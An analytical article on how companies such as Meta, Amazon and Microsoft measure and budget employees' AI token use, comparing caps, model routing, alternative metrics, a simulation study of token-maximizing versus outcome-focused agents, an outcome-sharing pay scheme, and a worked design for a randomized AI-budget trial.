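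Meta's performance system had tracked token use among hundreds of other measures, according to 龙's article *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In their guidance, Meta executives told managers to consider the quality and speed of people's work and the difficulty and scope of the problems they take on. They also disclosed that agents now assist with 93% of Meta's code changes. When nearly everyone uses agents, an adoption figure hardly distinguishes one engineer from another, so Meta lost little information by dropping it.

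Amazon has kept its volume measures while acknowledging their flaws in a memo to its software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), published on October 27. The company's engineering leaders call token use, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed", according to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026). They warn that treating such numbers as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated, but say the input measures have correlated well with the outputs that matter, and that engineers and managers may use them with judgement. Amazon has also adopted a measure called normalised deployments, which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, so its worth depends on how Amazon decides what is useful.

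The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the outputs include code changes, an agent that makes many trivial changes raises both token use and the output count. At JetBrains, where nobody had a target, the link between tokens and commits was weak.

The memo advises managers to look at teams at the tenth percentile of AI adoption to learn why they don't use AI effectively, and at teams at the ninetieth to check whether heavy use brings matching gains in delivery. Checking heavy users is an improvement on a leaderboard, but the check on light users is flawed because a tenth of teams will always be in the bottom tenth, even if every team uses AI as much as its work requires.

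Amazon also tells engineers that if AI doesn't help with their work, they should document why and tell their manager. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, likewise reports that Amazon wants staff to recognize when the technology doesn't help. Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, points out that an engineer who reports this may fall in the percentile that managers are watching. Whether engineers report honestly will depend on what happens to the first few who do.

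### What a cap rewards

A spending cap has no effect on most people. Landymore reports that about 350 Microsoft employees entered their AI spending in a shared spreadsheet, and the median was roughly $300 per 28 days. A $1,000 cap would not affect the median employee but would cut the highest spender's $28,000 by 96%. That person may have been moving a large system to a new programming language or may have left an agent repeating the same steps without progress, and the cap would stop either one.

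A spending cap would also miss much of the padding, because the Salesforce engineers who aimed slightly above the average did not need to go near the company's maximum.

In the padding model, a cap can reduce useful queries as well as padded ones if the company keeps rewarding use. With a reward of 2 per query, the employee who pads easily (*k* = 5) makes 4 useful queries and 10 padded ones. Under a cap of 6 queries, the same employee makes about 2.7 useful queries and 3.3 padded ones, because each padded query still earns the reward. A colleague with a lot of real work for AI (*θ* = 10, *k* = 1) makes 12 useful queries without the cap and 6 with it.

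| Policy | Surplus from the employee who pads easily | Surplus from the colleague with more real work |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 2 per query | 0 | 104 |
| Same reward, cap of 6 queries | 10.7 | 72 |
| No reward and no cap | 12 | 100 |

With the cap, the company gains 10.7 from the employee who pads and loses 32 from the colleague who uses AI heavily, so it benefits overall only if it has more than three such padding employees for every such heavy user. Dropping the reward works better than the cap for both employees.

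A spending cap also changes what people do below the limit. A manager who earns praise for finishing under budget has a reason to discourage useful work. If headquarters bases next year's budget on this year's spending, the same manager has a reason to use up what is left in December on unnecessary work. Engineers who are running short of budget may skip the final check of an agent's code because it already looks finished.

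Softer limits avoid some of this. Salesforce let engineers exceed the maximum by pressing a button, and Shopify asks people to confirm a sudden jump in spending. Both checks can stop a runaway agent while still letting engineers continue if they have a reason to.

### Cheaper models and shorter sessions

A company can also lower its bill without asking anyone to do less with AI. Jue Wang of Bain told the Associated Press in the same story on ABC News that many users choose Claude Opus for everything, including emails. Companies have therefore started looking for *model routing*, software that sends easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models.

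Suppose a routine call costs 20 cents on an expensive model and 4 cents on a cheap one. If the cheap model fails, the engineer repeats the call on the expensive one. If the calls are the only cost, routing them to the cheap model first saves money as long as it fails less than 80% of the time. But if each failure also takes five minutes of the engineer's time, at $1 a minute, routing saves money only if the cheap model fails less than about once in 32 calls. Routing therefore suits work where a failure is obvious at once, such as a search or a change that automatic tests cover.

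Shorter sessions reduce the context that an agent re-reads. In the earlier example, splitting 100 calls across two sessions cut the tokens sent from 10.9 million to 5.9 million. At $5 per million tokens for new input and a tenth of that for re-read context, this lowers the input cost from $6.39 to $3.92, a saving of 39%. If the agent has to reopen 50,000 tokens of files at the start of the second session, the saving falls to about 15%. Splitting a session therefore works best between tasks, when the agent no longer needs the old material.

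Neither method shows whether the work was worth doing. Both lower the cost of wasted work as well as useful work, but unlike a cap, they don't penalize the people who have the most use for AI.

### Alternatives to counting tokens

| Method | What the company records | Who could game it, and how | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several measures together | Releases, delays, failures, survey answers | Teams, by releasing trivial changes | Surveys and upkeep |
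| AI sessions linked to tasks | Tokens and time for each task, including abandoned ones | Developers, by charging idle sessions to real tasks | Labelling, and less privacy |
| Verified results per dollar | Tasks that pass an independent check, and the AI bill | Developers, by choosing easy tasks or writing weak tests | The checking |
| Team outcomes | Customers' use, revenue, reliability | Individuals, by relying on colleagues | Long waits and noisy results |
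| Temporary quota | Whether each person has tried the tool on real work | Anyone, by going through the motions once | Time to learn |
| Randomized access | Results under different AI budgets | Staff, by working harder while they have the larger budget | Delayed benefits for some staff |

DORA, the Google research programme, combines measures of how often a team releases software, how long a change takes to reach users, how often releases cause failures and how quickly the team recovers. SPACE, a framework published in 2021 by researchers from GitHub, Microsoft and the University of Victoria, covers satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency, and recommends choosing measures from at least three of these. A combination of measures is harder to game than a single one because a team that rushes to release more often should also cause more failures.

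Trivial releases can still distort it, though. If a team makes ten releases a month and one fails, its failure rate is 10%. Adding ten trivial releases that cannot fail doubles its release frequency and lowers its failure rate to 5%. These measures also describe how well a team delivers software without showing how much AI contributed.

Linking sessions to tasks would fill the gap in the JetBrains records, which could not show what engineers used tokens for when no commit resulted. The agent's software could attach the developer's current issue number to a session, and the developer could mark other sessions as research or learning. A company could then see, for example, that an $80 prototype led the team to drop a bad idea. But if managers can read every session, people may stop asking an agent the basic questions they are embarrassed to ask a colleague. Cornelißen already considers token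 counters a delicate matter in Germany. Reporting totals by type of work, without names, would protect people better and remove most of the reason to mislabel a session.

The metric "verified results per dollar" counts only work that passes a check the developer doesn't control. But dividing by cost can discourage worthwhile work. Suppose a developer uses $100 of tokens to complete ten tasks worth $1,000 each, and another $50 would complete two harder tasks of the same value. Completing them would gain the company $1,950 but lower the developer's score from 10 tasks per $100 to 8, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to stop after the first ten. Subtracting the cost from the value of the results avoids this problem, but someone has to estimate the value.

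Team outcomes come closest to what the company wants, but one person can do little to fake or improve them. If ten people split a bonus equally, someone whose extra work earns the company $1,000 receives a tenth of whatever part of that the company pays out. Outcomes also depend on prices, competitors and luck, so they are better for deciding which projects to continue than for judging an engineer's use of AI.

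A company can use a temporary quota for a narrower purpose, to check whether people have given the tool a fair try. Halving the quota at the Chinese medical-device company mostly removed padding, which suggests that a company can relax a requirement without losing much useful work. It could ask each person to try an agent on five real tasks, give them paid time to do it, and then stop counting. Anyone who does the tasks only to meet the quota would waste at most five tasks' worth of tokens.

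Of these methods, only randomized access separates the effect of AI from the differences between people who use it a lot and people who don't. Since many developers refuse to work without AI, it is usually better for a company to randomize the size of the budget or the order in which teams get a new tool.

### Simulated employees who spend or save

Xu and colleagues (October 2026) used their simulated employees to test the idea of verified results per dollar. Under token-max, an employee is told to "MAXIMIZE interaction token volume", and under outcome-max, to get a correct solution at minimum cost. They checked whether the final result was correct with tests that neither the employee nor the AI agent could see.

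Outcome-max more than halved token use on software repairs but reduced it less on other work. When the researchers also let the employee and the agent write down tactics after each round of repairs and reuse them, the gap in token use widened.

| Work | Success, token-max | Success, outcome-max | Tokens per task, token-max | Tokens per task, outcome-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs | 87.2% | 87.5% | 5,400 | 4,700 |
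| School mathematics | 89.8% | 92.2% | 2,400 | 1,300 |
| Competition mathematics | 57.2% | 57.4% | 5,700 | 4,600 |
| Repairs, after learning tactics | 55.8% | 63.0% | 262,700 | 91,500 |

These counts leave out context the agent re-read from the cache, which makes up most of the tokens in real coding sessions. The outcome-max group succeeded less often on the hardest repairs. This would be a serious drawback if it held up, but it comes from only five tasks.

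The extra tokens did not come mainly from polishing finished work. Token-max employees continued after the final correct version in 19.7% of attempts, versus 3.5% for the others, but only 5.6% of their tokens came after that point. Some earlier versions may also have been correct, so the true share could be higher. Still, telling people to stop once the tests pass might save fewer tokens than the totals suggest.

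The simulation is weak evidence of how employees respond to rewards, because its instructions prescribed the behaviour. When Xu and colleagues stated only the objective, both groups succeeded on 37.5% of tasks, and the outcome-max group used 175,400 tokens per task, compared with 183,400 in the other group. The estimated efficiency gain from outcome-max was 4.5%, with an interval from a 32% loss to a 62% gain.

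Real employees also have careers, colleagues and deadlines. They may ignore a metric, resent it, find new ways around it, or do careful work out of pride. A simulated employee has nothing to lose when a metric makes it look bad, so the experiment is better evidence of what happens to work when a supervisor asks for too much or too little checking than of how real employees respond to metrics.

### OutcomeShare

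Xu and colleagues also propose a payment scheme called OutcomeShare. The AI provider and the employee each receive a share of the value of every verified result, and an employee who approves faulty work pays a fine. The scheme sets the fine so that

*p · F = D*

where *p* is the chance that an audit catches the fault, *F* is the fine and *D* is the damage. If a fault does $200 of damage and audits catch one in four, the fine is $800. On average, the employee then loses as much from a fault as the company does.

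Employees who bear the full damage from faults have to be more cautious when they receive a smaller share of the value of correct work. Suppose a fault does as much damage as a correct result is worth. An employee who receives a fraction *s* of the value, and thinks the work is correct with probability *q*, gains on average from submitting it only if *q* is more than 1/(1 + *s*). They have to be about 91% sure if their share is 10%, and about 71% sure if it is 40%.

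The researchers applied these rules to work that the models had already produced, giving 40% to the employee and 10% to the provider.

| Behaviour and payment | Correct results per week | Faulty results per week | Company's weekly profit | Employee's weekly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-max, salary only | 9.8 | 15.6 | −$5,429 | $2,400 |
| Outcome-max, salary only | 38.3 | 61.3 | −$14,746 | $2,400 |
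| Outcome-max, OutcomeShare | 19.4 | 2.9 | $275 | $3,443 |

When employees submitted everything, about 61% of results were faulty under either behaviour. Outcome-max employees delivered four times as much, so they lost the company more money. In this calculation, checking results matters more than saving tokens.

The $275 profit is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of $1,176 to a gain of $2,161. The estimate assumes that each task is worth $240 per hour of human work, and the company loses money if that value is below about $215. It also assumes an inspection that is right 80% of the time, which the researchers did not build. Under a simpler rule, employees submit any work that is more likely right than wrong. That rule earned the company $2,865 a week but left the employee with $150 after fines. Few people would take that job, and many countries restrict an employer's right to fine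 its staff. A company could keep the useful part of the scheme by paying for independent checks and giving credit only for work that passes them.

### How a 50-person team could test its AI budget

Suppose a team of 50 engineers costs $12,500 per person a month, or $625,000 in total. Each engineer has an AI budget of $200 a month, and the team is considering raising it to $800. The increase would cost $30,000 a month, so output would have to rise by 4.8% to cover it.

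Before the test, the team collects three months of records on merged changes, review times, releases and incidents. A product manager who won't know anyone's AI budget rates the value of each planned task before work starts, so that ten trivial changes don't count as much as ten useful ones. The team writes down what result would justify the higher budget. Managers promise not to use anyone's figures in performance reviews. The team then randomly selects half the engineers to receive an AI budget of $800 a month for two months, after which the halves swap.

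During the test, the team records the bill for each model, the hours people spend on review, and when any new model arrives. It also links sessions to tasks. Because both halves work at the same time and later swap, a new model or a holiday should not favour either budget much.

Afterwards, the team compares each engineer's output under the two budgets. Suppose an engineer's output typically differs by 30% from one two-month period to the next for reasons other than AI. Chance alone would then shift the average for 50 engineers by about 4% (30%/√50), so the 95% interval extends about 8 percentage points either way. If average output rises by 12%, the true gain is probably between 4% and 20%.

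If the extra output is worth what the engineers' time costs, 12% more output is worth $75,000 a month. The team subtracts $30,000 for tokens. The comparison misses the cost of reviewing the extra code because engineers with either budget review each other's work. One more hour of review per person a week costs about $17,000 a month. If later repairs cost another $8,000, the team gains $20,000 a month. If the extra tasks are worth only 60% as much as the usual ones, it loses $10,000. Even at full value, statistical uncertainty alone means the result could be anywhere from a loss of $32,000 to a gain of $72,000.

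A longer test would narrow that range, but some questions would remain. Engineers who learn a better method with $800 may keep using it with $200, which would hide part of the benefit. Those who want to keep the larger budget may work harder while they have it. The team could assign budgets to groups of five instead of individuals, so that each group reviews its own extra code, but it would then compare ten groups instead of 50 people.

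The test also can't show what the engineers would produce without any AI, since everyone keeps at least $200. It can't show whether junior engineers are learning less, or whether customers will still use the new features in a year. The team should keep tracking repairs for at least six months, though it will probably be using a different model by then.
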